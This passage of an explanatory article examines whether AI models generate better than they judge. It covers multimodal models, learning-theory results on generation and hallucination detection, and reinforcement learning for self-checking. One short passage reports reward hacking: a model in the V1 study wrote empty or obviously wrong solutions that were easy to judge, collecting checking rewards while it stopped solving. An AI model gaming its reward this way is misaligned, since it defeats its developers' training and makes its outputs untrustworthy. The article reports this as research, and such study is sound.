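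A model could do this by memorising whole portraits without learning their separate features. In a second experiment, the researchers therefore gave invented names to shapes, colours, positions and patterns, and tested the models on new combinations. Janus-Pro put the shape in the right position in about 97% of its pictures, but it scored below the 25% expected from guessing when asked in words which position a name referred to.

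Aerni and colleagues changed only the language model at the centre of each system, so the new knowledge wasn't stored in a separate image component. A person who had learned to draw a triangle for an invented word could presumably say that the word meant "triangle", but the study didn't test people.

The same paper reports a similar gap in ChatGPT-5. The model drew nine famous film posters from memory and described the same posters in separate conversations. The pictures failed about 6% of the requirements on a checklist, and the descriptions failed 45%. For a Harry Potter poster, the description gave Harry a wand instead of the Sword of Gryffindor.

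These percentages probably exaggerate the difference. When a picture or description contained a major invention, such as an extra character, the researchers added a checklist item requiring its absence. The pictures contained no such inventions, so these items counted almost entirely against the descriptions. But the added items don't explain why smaller factual mistakes were also about five times as common in the descriptions. The researchers also excluded models that couldn't draw the posters accurately. ChatGPT-5 may use a separate model to draw.

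### A newer test of what drawing teaches

A similar gap appears in SenseNova-U1, a 2026 model that works on pixels without separate pretrained image encoders, so separate encoders can't be the whole explanation. Li, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested it alongside BAGEL and GLM-Omni in *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* They invented 350 facts and taught them to the models only through pictures. For instance, the prompt asked for "Arvenbrock's jersey" and the training picture showed the number 10, which the text never mentioned.

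SenseNova-U1 then drew 61% of the facts correctly but answered only 20% of the text questions correctly, where guessing would score 16%. For jersey numbers, it drew 88% correctly but answered none of the questions correctly. GLM-Omni scored 54% on drawing and 15% on answering, and BAGEL scored 31% and 9%.

The comparison favours drawing, because the researchers took the drawing prompts from the training data while the text questions were new. A model could have reproduced a memorised picture. Aerni and colleagues avoided that problem by testing new combinations and also found a gap, although they used older models.

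The models could use some of the missing knowledge when they drew a picture before answering. The researchers first gave the models extra training on half of the invented subjects, including examples of drawing a picture, examining it and then answering, then tested them on the other half. GLM-Omni answered 27% of those questions correctly in words alone and 41% when it drew a picture first. On jersey numbers, its score rose from zero to 36%. The model evidently had some of the knowledge but didn't use it when it answered directly.

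### Missing knowledge, missing reasoning and failed transfer

A unified model can also know an answer in words and fail to draw it. Suppose it draws the wrong flower when asked for one that people often give on Mother's Day. It may not know that carnations are a common gift, it may fail to work out that the prompt means carnations, or it may work this out without the result reaching the drawing side. Niu, Jin and colleagues (2025) designed UniSandbox to separate these causes, in *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?*

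To test reasoning, UniSandbox uses prompts that require the model to work out what to draw. One prompt is for as many erasers as 3 − 2. Another states that A means 1 and 1 means a cat, and is for a picture of the animal that A represents. To test knowledge, the researchers taught the model's question-answering side facts about invented characters, checked that it had learned them, and then asked for pictures that depended on those facts.

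BAGEL did much better when it wrote out its reasoning before drawing:

| Task | Drew directly | Wrote first, then drew |
|---|---|---|
| One-step arithmetic | 7% | 60% |
| Three-step arithmetic | 4% | 23% |
| One-step symbol rule | 0% | 75% |
| Three-step symbol rule | 0% | 46% |
| Character's name given, draw the character or a favourite thing | 10% | 63% |
| Facts given, draw the character | 0% | 15% |

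For arithmetic, symbol rules and facts recalled from a name, BAGEL could often find the answer in words and then draw it, but it didn't do the first step when asked to draw directly. Most of its initial failures on these tasks therefore weren't caused by missing knowledge or an inability to reason. The last row requires the model to go from facts to a name. It had learned the facts about each name, and language models often can't recall such facts in the reverse direction, so writing first helps little if the model can't find the character in words either.

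Training can also teach a model to do some of this reasoning as it draws. Niu and colleagues collected pictures that BAGEL had drawn after reasoning, kept those it judged correct, and trained it on the prompts and pictures without the written reasoning. Its score for drawing one-step arithmetic without writing out its reasoning first rose from 7% to 29%.

Even when a model writes the right answer before drawing, its picture may leave that answer out. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in *GIR-Bench*, a benchmark for drawing that requires reasoning. Given a prompt that described a famous phrase without quoting it, BAGEL correctly identified the phrase as "I Have a Dream" and wrote a more explicit prompt, but its picture still lacked the words. When the researchers gave BAGEL that explicit prompt as a new request, it drew the words correctly. BAGEL could therefore both infer the phrase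 and draw it, so the best explanation is that it failed to use what it had inferred when drawing the first picture.

UniSandbox and this example support the weak-link claim, but they show a model drawing worse than it answers. The invented portraits and jerseys show the opposite. The stronger skill depends partly on which one was trained.

According to *UMM-JEPA* (2026), earlier controlled studies found that training a model to answer questions helps it draw, while extra training in drawing doesn't consistently help it answer. But *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) notes that recent studies often reach different conclusions about how much training in one skill helps the other.

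One reason may be where new knowledge enters the network. In *Where a New Concept Must Enter* (2026), researchers linked an invented word to a known object by editing the numbers inside a model. The edit made the model draw the object when applied at layer 7, but had no effect on the drawing when applied at layer 14. Making drawing and answering share more of the network may not be enough to close the gap. *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) reports that the two tasks provide useful information for each other in training, but that one dominates when both must use the same computation path.

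### Details that the answering side misses

The drawing side may hold visual details that would help a model answer. Ru and colleagues looked for them in six unified models, using 2,084 pairs of pictures that differed in an object, an attribute such as colour, a count or a spatial relation. For each pair they made a control picture, which changed the same region by the same amount but kept its meaning, for example by altering the lighting. They then measured how strongly each encoder's output responded to the two changes:

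Sensitivity = log(response to the meaningful change) − log(response to the control)

The drawing side was more sensitive in all 24 comparisons, which covered six models and four kinds of change. For attribute changes in BAGEL, the drawing side's average sensitivity was 0.76, compared with 0.30 for the answering side. The meaningful change typically moved the drawing side's numbers about 2.1 times as much as the control did, and the answering side's about 1.3 times.

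The drawing side also responded to changes that had little effect on the answering side. On average, the drawing side alone responded more than twice as strongly to the change as to the control in 28% of cases, and the answering side alone did so in 2.5%. Shuffling small blocks of each picture reduced the drawing side's lead in all 24 comparisons, so the lead depends partly on how the picture is arranged.

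An autoencoder has to preserve a picture's details to rebuild it, but it can do this without recognising them, as an image file does. An encoder's sensitivity to a change therefore doesn't show that the drawing side of the model recognises what changed. The diffusion classifiers described earlier provide more direct evidence of recognition.

Ru and colleagues then tested whether the extra detail was useful. They compressed the drawing side's numbers into 256 tokens and added components that let the answering side look up relevant details while processing a question. They tried this on BAGEL, Janus-Pro and Lance, another unified model, and compared each with a version that had only ordinary fine-tuning on the same question-answering data. These are the average scores on five tests of visual detail, spatial relations and medical images:

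| Model | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | With drawing-side information | Gain over fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 49.67% | 53.60% | 59.58% | 5.98 points |
| Janus-Pro | 36.97% | 44.92% | 48.48% | 3.56 points |
| Lance | 34.66% | 41.43% | 45.30% | 3.87 points |

Accuracy rose on every test for all three models. Some of the gain may come from the added components themselves, which the ordinary versions lacked and the researchers had first trained on a million images. Testing a version in which the same components take their input from the answering side's own encoder would show how much the drawing side's information contributed.

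Most of the gain came when the text BAGEL was processing determined which details it looked up. On VStar-Bench, which tests small details, BAGEL scored 39.3% after ordinary fine-tuning, 40.8% when the researchers placed the compressed drawing-side tokens beside its usual visual input, and 47.1% with text-guided lookup.

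## What learning from good examples alone can teach

The task that developers use to train a unified model partly determines whether it is better at drawing or at answering. Language models first learn a single task, predicting text that people wrote, and West and colleagues suggest that this may be why the models write better than they understand. Theorists have since proved several results relevant to this idea, some of which seem to contradict each other.

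### What pretraining rewards

In pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training, developers adjust its weights to make human-written text as probable as possible. The usual objective, as Kalai and colleagues set it out, is to minimise the cross-entropy loss:

Loss = average of −log p̂(x) over the training texts x

Here p̂(x) is the probability that the model assigns to the whole text x, so a lower loss means a better fit. Each token adds to the loss. If a training text continues "So long and thanks for" with "all", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, that token adds 0.82. Raising the probability to 0.60 would reduce this to 0.51.

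The loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. If that probability was 0.44, the loss is the same whether the remaining 0.56 went to "the" and "your", also reasonable continuations, or to "banana". Probabilities must add up to 1, so making one continuation more likely makes others less likely, but this affects good text that wasn't in the data as well as bad text. The model can learn to distinguish good text from bad only from patterns in the text it was trained on.

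The loss is lowest when the model writes each text as often as people do, including their mistakes. If 5% of articles on a subject repeat a myth, a model that fitted them perfectly would repeat it about 5% of the time. *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) simplifies when it describes language models as trained on "exclusively positive" examples, because web text contains many errors, and people point some of them out in corrections, marked exams and forum arguments. But most errors are not labelled, and people presumably publish far more answers than evaluations of other people's answers.

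### The causes West and colleagues proposed

West and colleagues proposed three main causes of the generative AI paradox but tested none of them. One is the training objective, which directly rewards reproducing text and rewards understanding only when it helps the model do so.

A model also imitates a huge number of authors, so it may learn what is typical of documents, such as their style, at the expense of the details that tests of understanding cover. Reading all of Wikipedia would take the average person over 32 years. A model has seen far more text than any person, so it may already have seen solutions that people have to work out.

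Imitating many authors could also make a model contradict itself. Suppose 70% of writers call a tomato a fruit and 30% call it a vegetable. Each writer is consistent, but a model that answered in those proportions would contradict itself across two separate conversations 42% of the time. This might help explain why a model writes an example of a concept and later rejects it. It is a weaker explanation for wrong answers about an article in the prompt, because a good imitator should agree with the text it is continuing.

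The remaining cause is commercial pressure. People find generating harder than understanding, so a machine that generates is more valuable, and developers may have chosen designs and training methods that favour generation.

No one appears to have tested the effect of many authors or of commercial pressure. The evidence on the training objective is indirect. The two FLAN models, which learned to restore missing text, gained more from choosing among their answers than most ordinary models, but they also differed in other ways. A direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models from scratch, adding many labelled errors to the training text of only one.

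### Teaching facts through true statements

The closest experiment taught existing models new facts using only true statements. Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, such as a cure called Hoibalbali for a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and wrote ten sentences stating each one. They trained eight open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on these sentences. They then asked the models to state each fact and, separately, to judge whether a candidate answer, either right or wrong, was correct.

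All the models learned to judge the facts before they could produce them. At one stage, they could judge well above chance while producing almost no right answers. More training usually closed the gap, though one small model, Phi-4 Mini, still judged better than it generated at the end. Training on good examples alone therefore didn't make the models generate better than they judged here. But these models could already follow instructions, so they may have learned to judge answers from earlier training that included labelled errors. Davidson and colleagues note that nobody has tested this directly in pretraining.

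GPT-5.4, a commercial model, showed the same pattern with real facts. When asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, it was right 50% of the time. It accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones, for a balanced accuracy of 84%, or 68% after correcting for guessing.

The results were different when a fact changed. The researchers rewrote every training sentence to give a new answer and continued training. The models began to give the new answer and almost never gave the old one, but they accepted both when asked to judge. No training sentence had said that the old answer was now wrong. If a model always behaved this way, it would generate the right answer every time, but its balanced accuracy would be 50% when the wrong candidate was the old answer. Training on true statements alone can therefore produce a reversed gap, although the gap depends on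 the choice of wrong answer.

Davidson and colleagues used weekly music charts to look for the same effect in commercial models. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 were less likely to reject a song that had held the same position in a neighbouring week than a random song from the top ten. That fits with the models having retained superseded facts, but they may also have been unsure which week was which.

### Producing valid strings without knowing the language

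Learning theory gives a reason generating could be easier than judging. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) builds on a learning model that Mark Gold introduced in 1967. A "language" in this model is any set of strings, such as all grammatical sentences or all true statements. The learner knows a list of candidate languages, one of which is the true language, K. It sees one string from K at a time, in any order, and every string in K eventually appears. It never sees a string outside K, and nobody tells it whether its guesses are right.

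The learner can have one of two goals. If Sₜ is the set of strings it has seen by step t, then after some finite step it must always succeed at the following:

| Goal | What the learner gives at step t | When it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | A language L from the list | L = K |
| Generation | A string a | a is in K but not in Sₜ |

Suppose that K is the set of multiples of some unknown positive whole number, and the learner has seen 12, 24 and 36. The unknown number must be 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 12. Multiples of 12, such as 48, are valid in all six cases, so the learner can keep generating new valid numbers forever. But it can't yet tell whether 18 is valid, because 18 is in K only if the unknown number is 1, 2, 3 or 6.

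In this case, the learner will eventually identify the language if it always guesses the greatest common divisor of the numbers it has seen. The unknown number is a multiple of itself, so it must appear at some point, and the guess is right from then on. The learner never receives confirmation that its guess is right, but the definition doesn't require any.

Identification becomes impossible with a slightly richer list. Let the candidates be all sequences of evenly spaced integers that either have a starting point and go up forever, such as 3, 7, 11 and so on, or continue forever in both directions. An opponent can defeat any learner as follows:

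1. Show 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on until the learner guesses "every integer from 0 up". It must do so at some point, because that may be the true language.
2. Show −1, then continue upwards until the learner guesses "every integer from −1 up".
3. Show −2, and carry on in the same way.

The opponent eventually shows every integer, so the true language is the set of all integers, but the learner guesses a different language infinitely many times. Generating valid integers is still easy. After seeing 3 and 7, the learner can generate 11, 15 and 19, because the true spacing must divide 4 and every sequence continues upwards.

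Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generation is possible for every countable list of infinite languages (one that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on). Sometimes no new string belongs to every candidate language that fits the examples, so their learner has to generate a string that may not be in the true language. At step t, it considers the first t languages and discards any that don't contain every example so far. A remaining language is "critical" if every earlier remaining language contains all its strings, and the learner generates from the last critical language.

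This works because K eventually becomes critical and stays so. Any critical language after K on the list is then a subset of K, so its strings are valid too. The learner never determines which language is K, but it can still generate valid strings from a guess that is too small, even though that guess would be wrong if the task were to identify K.

But the learner may produce only a tiny part of K. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) reports that a later method covers at least half of K, which is the most any method can guarantee when the examples may use up the other half. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) proves that, for most lists, a broad class of generators, including those that predict the next token, can't both avoid invalid strings and cover all of K.

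### Why errors are harder to detect

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, added a judge to this setting. The judge sees valid strings from K and can check whether a language model is able to produce any given string. If G is the set of everything the model can produce, the judge must eventually give the right answer to one question:

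Is every string in G also in K?

They proved that a judge can do this exactly when a learner could identify K. A judge that has identified K can search G for strings that aren't in K. Conversely, a learner could use a reliable error detector to identify K by giving it each candidate language in turn, as though the candidate were a model's output. If a candidate lacks a valid string, the examples will eventually rule it out. If it contains all the valid strings and some invalid ones, no example can rule it out, but the detector will eventually flag it. The first candidate on the list to survive both checks is K.

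The evenly spaced sequences therefore have no reliable detector. If a model can produce every integer, its negative numbers are errors when K starts at 0 but not when K extends in both directions, and a judge that sees only valid numbers can't always tell which kind of K it has. Karbasi and colleagues mistakenly give the multiples of an unknown number as an example of a class without a detector. A learner can identify that number from the greatest common divisor of the examples, so by their theorem the class must have a detector.

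The impossibility result applies to judging everything a model can produce, so it doesn't directly cover tests in which a model marks one answer at a time. A judge could eventually be right about any single string by rejecting it until it appeared among the examples. This judge would be useless in practice, because it would reject every new valid string.

Labelled errors remove the obstacle. If the judge eventually sees every possible string, labelled valid or invalid, it only has to watch for a string labelled invalid that the model can produce. If there is one, it will appear at some point. This proves that detection is possible for every countable list, but the judge is only looking up labels it has been given. A real judge has a limited number of labels and must generalise from them.

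The labels must also mark the distinction the judge has to make. *Flood and Harvest* (2026) considers a system meant to generate valuable mathematics, with a checker that flags only false statements. The checker never labels a true but trivial statement as bad, so it doesn't help separate trivial statements from valuable ones. Other kinds of information can also help. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (2026) describes research that made identification possible by also showing the learner the steps a machine takes to accept each string.

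### Turning a generator into a judge

Kalai and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that a model which generates well must contain a good classifier. Let V be the set of valid strings and E the set of plausible errors, with |V| and |E| the number of strings in each. Their classifier reads the model's probabilities as judgments and accepts a string x when

p̂(x) > 1/|E|

They test it on an equal mixture of valid training examples and errors picked at random from E. The model's error rate when generating then satisfies

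Generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − |V|/|E| − δ

The term δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of training texts and the share of the model's own texts that the classifier accepts.

Both kinds of classification mistake lead to errors in generation. If the classifier accepts a wrong string, the model gives that string a probability above 1/|E| and will sometimes write it. If the classifier rejects 20% of the real text, a well-calibrated model also writes rejected strings about 20% of the time. Nearly all of these will be errors if errors far outnumber valid strings.

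Suppose a model knows the birthdays of 80 people out of 100 and guesses evenly among 365 dates for the rest. Each person has 364 wrong dates, so the classifier accepts a date if its probability is above 1/364. It makes no mistakes about the 80 known birthdays. For the other 20 people, every date has a probability of 1/365, so it rejects them all, including the right one. It therefore misclassifies 10% of the mixed test. The bound implies a generation error of at least 19.7%, and the actual figure is 19.9%.

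The classifier in this example is 90% accurate and the generator about 80%, but judging is no easier than generating once the scores are corrected for guessing, because 90% on a half-and-half test becomes 0.80. In general, the bound guarantees that the corrected judging score is at least the generating score minus the sum of |V|/|E| and δ. If those terms are small, the generating score can be only slightly higher than the corrected judging score on this particular test.

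The guarantee doesn't extend to hard negatives, which are wrong answers that seem plausible. Suppose a model gives someone's real birthday, 4 March, a probability of 40% and gives 10 July the other 60%. The classifier accepts both dates and correctly rejects the remaining 363, so its balanced accuracy against random wrong dates is 99.9%. But if a test offers only 4 March and 10 July, the model will always choose 10 July because it gives that date the higher probability, even though it would write the correct date 40% of the time. The errors in West and colleagues' summary test were hard negatives, so GPT-4's low score doesn't conflict with the guarantee.

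A model can classify well and still generate badly. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) demonstrates this with routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Models learned to recognise such routes, using the probability they assigned to each one, but did not learn to produce them. This is consistent with *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which gives only a lower limit on generation errors.

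### How both results can be true

A model can generate without error and still be a poor classifier if it produces only some of the valid outputs. Suppose the outputs are the numbers from 1 to 1,200, and the valid ones are the 200 multiples of 6. A generator trained on 12, 24 and 36 might produce only multiples of 12, each equally often, and so never make an error. Used as a classifier, it would accept the 100 multiples of 12 and reject everything else, including the other 100 valid numbers, such as 18. Its balanced accuracy would be 75%.

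This is consistent with the bound because the generator is badly calibrated. The classifier accepts everything the generator writes but only half of the valid numbers, so δ is 0.5. With a classification error of 0.25 and |V|/|E| equal to 0.2, the lower bound on the generation error is only −0.2.

This generator gives 18 a probability of zero, so its pretraining loss would become infinite as soon as 18 appeared in the training text. Kalai and colleagues show that a nonzero δ means the model could lower its loss by rescaling its probabilities, so pretraining tends to make δ small. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a learner can generate valid strings without fully knowing which strings are valid, but their learner does this by being free to ignore some valid strings. A model trained to match all human writing can't ignore them.

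Neither setting closely matches a real language model. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner has perfect data and unlimited time, and unlike real models, it eventually stops making errors. The number of examples it needs can also be impractical. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2025), in a paper also titled *Language Generation in the Limit*, found this to be true even for regular languages, which very simple machines can recognise. Butoi and Cotterell (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit*, report that a finite amount of feedback can sometimes exponentially reduce the number of examples needed.

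Generating can still be easier than judging when data and computing time are limited. Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis (2026) showed this in *PAC Learning to Sample*, under a standard cryptographic assumption. They constructed a family of languages that a program can quickly learn to generate from. But no efficient program can learn to judge, with few mistakes, whether strings belong to a language in the family when an opponent chooses their order, even if it is told the right answer after each guess. The researchers adapted the family from one in which judging randomly drawn strings is easy, so the result concerns an especially demanding kind of judging.

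Karbasi and colleagues argue that detecting errors should be even harder in practice than in their simplified setting. That doesn't follow, because real training text includes some corrections, and a judge can be useful without being right about everything a model might write. Their result also concerns lists of languages in general, whereas the true statements about a subject may have more structure than the worst case.

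The main unrealistic assumptions in Kalai and colleagues' theory are that the training text has no errors and that the errors the judge faces are random. Their bound also doesn't cover a model's written verdicts, and their argument that δ is small applies only to pretraining. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning but less so afterwards, so the bound may guarantee little about a finished chatbot. But training after pretraining can also give the model feedback on its own wrong answers, which both theories leave out.

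## Whether training models to answer also teaches them to check

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which follows pretraining, a program marks a model's answers and developers train the model on the marks. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) traces the term to the training recipe for Tülu 3, an open model, and credits DeepSeek-R1 with making the method popular. Unlike pretraining, this training gives a model feedback on its own wrong answers, so it might also teach the model to recognise them.

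### Rewarding right answers

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, But Verify*, give an example problem, which is to find the smallest positive multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. The answer is 2220. In the simplest version of the method, the model writes a group of solutions, perhaps eight, and a program compares each final answer with the answer key. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The program then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

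Advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of the eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the right solutions more probable and the tokens in the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to the advantages. If only one answer is right, its advantage rises to 2.65. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

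This version of the method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), also limits how much each update can change. If ρ is a token's new probability divided by its old one, and A is the advantage, then training tries to maximise

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where "clip" keeps ρ between the two limits. With ε at 0.2, a token in a right solution that started at a probability of 0.40 earns nothing more after it reaches 0.48.

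The reward depends only on the final answer, so a solution that reaches the correct answer by a lucky mistake gets the same reward as one with sound reasoning. Nobody asks the model during training whether an answer is right. Training changes the same weights that the model uses to judge answers, so its judgment may improve, but only as a side effect.

### Rewarding right verdicts

The same method can train a model to check answers if the reward depends on whether its verdict is correct. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, gave a model one of its own answers and asked whether it was correct. Suppose the answer is 222, which is wrong, and three of the model's eight assessments end in "incorrect". Those three earn a reward of 1 and, by the same formula as before, have an advantage of 1.29, while the five that approve 222 have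 an advantage of −0.77.

Chen and colleagues balanced each training batch so that half of the answers were right. Without this balance, a model that usually fails could earn high rewards by rejecting every answer. They also left out problems on which all of the model's answers were wrong.

They used three small Qwen2.5 models and trained each for 1,000 steps on mathematics, either to answer or to check. They then had the models judge solutions by another model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. These are the shares of correct verdicts:

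| Model size | Before training | After training to answer | After training to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that training a model to answer doesn't bring a corresponding improvement in checking. The two smaller models fit that conclusion, since one didn't improve at checking and the other got worse. But the largest model's checking score rose 4.4 points after training only to answer, nearly as much as the 5.0 points it gained from training to check. The table's results for these three models are too mixed to support a general rule.

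These are also plain accuracies, and Chen and colleagues don't report how many of the solutions were correct. The smallest model scored 45.6%, below the 50% that a coin toss would average whatever the share of correct solutions. The model may have strongly favoured one verdict or often failed to give one in the required form. Training it to check could correct either problem without making it much better at finding mistakes.

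### Models that approve their own answers

The table shows how well models judge another model's work. Chen and colleagues' evidence on how models judge their own answers comes mainly from the smallest of the three. Liu and colleagues tested this at all three sizes, using Qwen2.5 models without instruction training. They trained some models only to answer and others to answer and check in the same step. These are averages over five mathematics tests:

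| Model size | Answers right, trained only to answer | Verdicts right, trained only to answer | Answers right, trained on both | Verdicts right, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 24.0% | 26.8% | 24.4% | 74.5% |
| 3 billion | 32.5% | 35.8% | 33.5% | 74.3% |
| 7 billion | 41.7% | 46.6% | 42.9% | 69.2% |

The models trained only to answer scored just 3 to 5 points higher for their verdicts than for their answers, barely better than if they had approved every answer. *FABSVer* (2026) likewise describes models trained with verifiable rewards as often overconfident about their own output.

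The improvement from training on both answering and checking is harder to interpret. After this training, the smallest model scored 74.5% at checking, but 75.6% of its answers were wrong, so it could have scored up to 75.6% by rejecting every answer. It may mostly have switched from approving too much to rejecting too much. Rejecting everything would have given the 7-billion-parameter model at most 57.1%, so that model did learn to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. When Liu and colleagues used its verdicts to weight a vote among four of its answers, accuracy rose by 1.9 points over an ordinary majority vote. The 3-billion-parameter model gained only 0.2 points.

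The digits problem shows that a solution can contain a phrase such as "let me check" without a useful check. The 7-billion-parameter model trained only to answer proposed 222, wrote "Let's verify", and confirmed that 222 is divisible by 2 and by 3. But a multiple of 30 must also be divisible by 5, and 222 isn't. The model trained on both tasks answered 2220 and checked that it ends in 0 and that its digits add up to a multiple of 3.

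### How learning to check affects answering

Chen and colleagues' more surprising result is that models trained only to check answered about as well as models trained only to answer. They also tried alternating between the two kinds of training. These are averages over six mathematics tests, with the average length of a solution in tokens:

| Model size | Trained to answer | Trained to check | Alternating | Length, trained to answer | Length, trained to check |
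|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 22.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 29.4% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 40.3% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

The models trained to check wrote much shorter solutions. At 7 billion parameters, they used about a quarter as many tokens for nearly the same accuracy. At every model size, alternating gave averages 0.9 to 2.5 points higher than training only to answer, though it also required extra computation.

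The comparison lacks the untrained models' scores, so it doesn't show how much either kind of training helped. A separate test suggests that training to answer may not have helped much. In that test, Chen and colleagues included the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model and scored each model by a majority vote among its answers. Averaged over four sets of problems, the untrained model and the one trained to answer both scored about 23%, and the one trained to check scored about 25%.

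Liu and colleagues also tested the instruction-trained 7-billion-parameter model that Chen and colleagues started from. Without further training, it solved 73.8% of MATH500, a standard set of 500 problems. In Chen and colleagues' tests, it solved 70.9% after training to answer and 74.7% after training to check. Training to answer may therefore have improved this model little, which would make matching its score by training to check a weaker result. However, the two studies sampled answers differently, so their figures aren't strictly comparable, and the smallest model's scores do suggest a large gain from training.

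Chen and colleagues attribute the shorter solutions to better error detection, which lets a model skip pointless checks. To test this, they had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into partial solutions to 1,545 problems, then asked models to continue the solutions. Compared with the untrained model, the model trained to check reached the right answer significantly more often, while the model trained to answer did only slightly better.

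Learning to check may help a model answer simply because checking gives it practice at solving problems. In the task Chen and colleagues define, the model sees the problem and a final answer, apparently without the reasoning that produced it. To decide whether an answer such as 222 is right, the model may have to solve the problem itself, and training would then reward it for reaching the right result. If so, the experiment is weaker evidence about whether a general skill at finding mistakes carries over to answering.

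Rewarding a model for both answering and checking can also go wrong. *V1* (2026), which trained a model to write solutions and compare pairs of them, describes a loop in which the model starts to write empty or obviously wrong solutions, which are easy to judge. The model then earns rewards for checking while it stops solving problems. To prevent this, the researchers included only pairs with at least one correct solution in the comparison training. With this rule, the model trained on both tasks answered better than one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

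### How an easier task can still go badly

The Meituan LongCat Team (2026) used the same idea on a much larger model, which has 560 billion parameters, about 27 billion of them active for each token. In *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report*, they write that even advanced models that produce good solutions often struggle to judge whether those solutions are correct. They also call checking "a comparatively easier task" than generating, and report that it typically earns higher rewards.

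These statements are compatible, partly because one task can be easier than another and still be hard. Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of difficult problems and, when shown a set of solutions of which half are correct, judges 70% of them accurately. It earns more reward for checking than for solving, but 30% of its verdicts are wrong. Random guesses would be right 50% of the time, so a higher reward for checking needn't mean that the model is good at it.

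Checking can also be easier to learn than answering, yet a model may not have learned it. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) treats a solution as a chain of deductions from the problem to the answer. To write a solution, a model has to find a whole chain that works, but to check one it only has to test each deduction. Dividing 2220 by 30 is quicker than finding 2220, although ruling out every smaller number takes longer. A model trained only to answer gets no reward for testing the deductions in someone else's solution. When Liu and colleagues did reward models for this, the models' checking generally improved faster than their answering.

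A model's own mistakes may also become harder to find as it improves. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models judge one another's answers to mathematics, knowledge and reasoning questions. Judges rejected far fewer wrong answers when a stronger model had written them, but accepted only slightly more of the right ones. Better solvers were usually better judges too, but on the hardest problems this advantage appeared only above a certain level of ability. A model that improves at both solving and judging can therefore still struggle to judge its own answers.

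The LongCat team start training the model to check its own work once its answers stop improving. They focus on difficult cases and tie the effect of this training to the quality of the solutions, so that the model can't benefit from the kind of shortcut described in *V1*. They report faster training and better answers, but no scores for checking and no separate measurement of how much this step helped. Three of Chen's co-authors also work at Meituan, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

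### Larger reasoning models

Chen and colleagues tested no models above 7 billion parameters. Evidence from larger models suggests that training models to reason does make them better at checking, but mostly at checking other models' work. Lu and colleagues compared Qwen models of up to 72 billion parameters before and after training that included GRPO. The Qwen3 models improved at solving problems by 35.4% on average and became much better at checking answers from other model families. But when they judged their own answers, they accepted more of the wrong ones than before.

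They may not have become worse at finding a given mistake, because after training they were judging a different set of answers. Those answers had fewer mistakes, and probably subtler ones, since many of these models already check their work while solving. Testing each model on the same set of its earlier answers, before and after training, would show whether its judgment had changed.

Training seems to matter more than size. When Pandit and colleagues had models judge whether whole olympiad solutions were correct, Qwen2.5-72B had a balanced accuracy of 61.1%. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model from the newer family, scored 77.6%, and Qwen3-32B scored only 67.9%. OpenAI's two open models, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, both scored about 84%, and GPT-5 scored 89.7%. With only 200 solutions, differences of a few points may be due to chance, but the 16.5-point gap between Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-72B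 is less likely to be. The two Qwen families differ in more than reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't show how much of that gap reinforcement learning caused.

Larger models may still be less lenient. The smaller open models that Naik and colleagues tested accepted flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often, on average, than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They rejected correct proofs about as often as the larger models did, so their disadvantage came almost entirely from missing errors.

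Some reasoning models can recognise mistakes they make when writing. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tested 24 models on proofs in a simple logical language that software can check. Models often wrote an invalid step in a proof, then correctly rejected the same step when they saw it alone. In these cases, they evaluated better than they generated. But a single step is easier to judge than a whole proof, so the result doesn't show that these models could have found the mistake in context.

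### Teaching a large model to judge its own proofs

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of the problem in a large model. It reports that models rewarded for correct final answers often accept proofs with obvious flaws. That alone is weak evidence that models write proofs better than they check them, because these models also wrote many invalid proofs. Rewarding final answers had not taught them to do either reliably.

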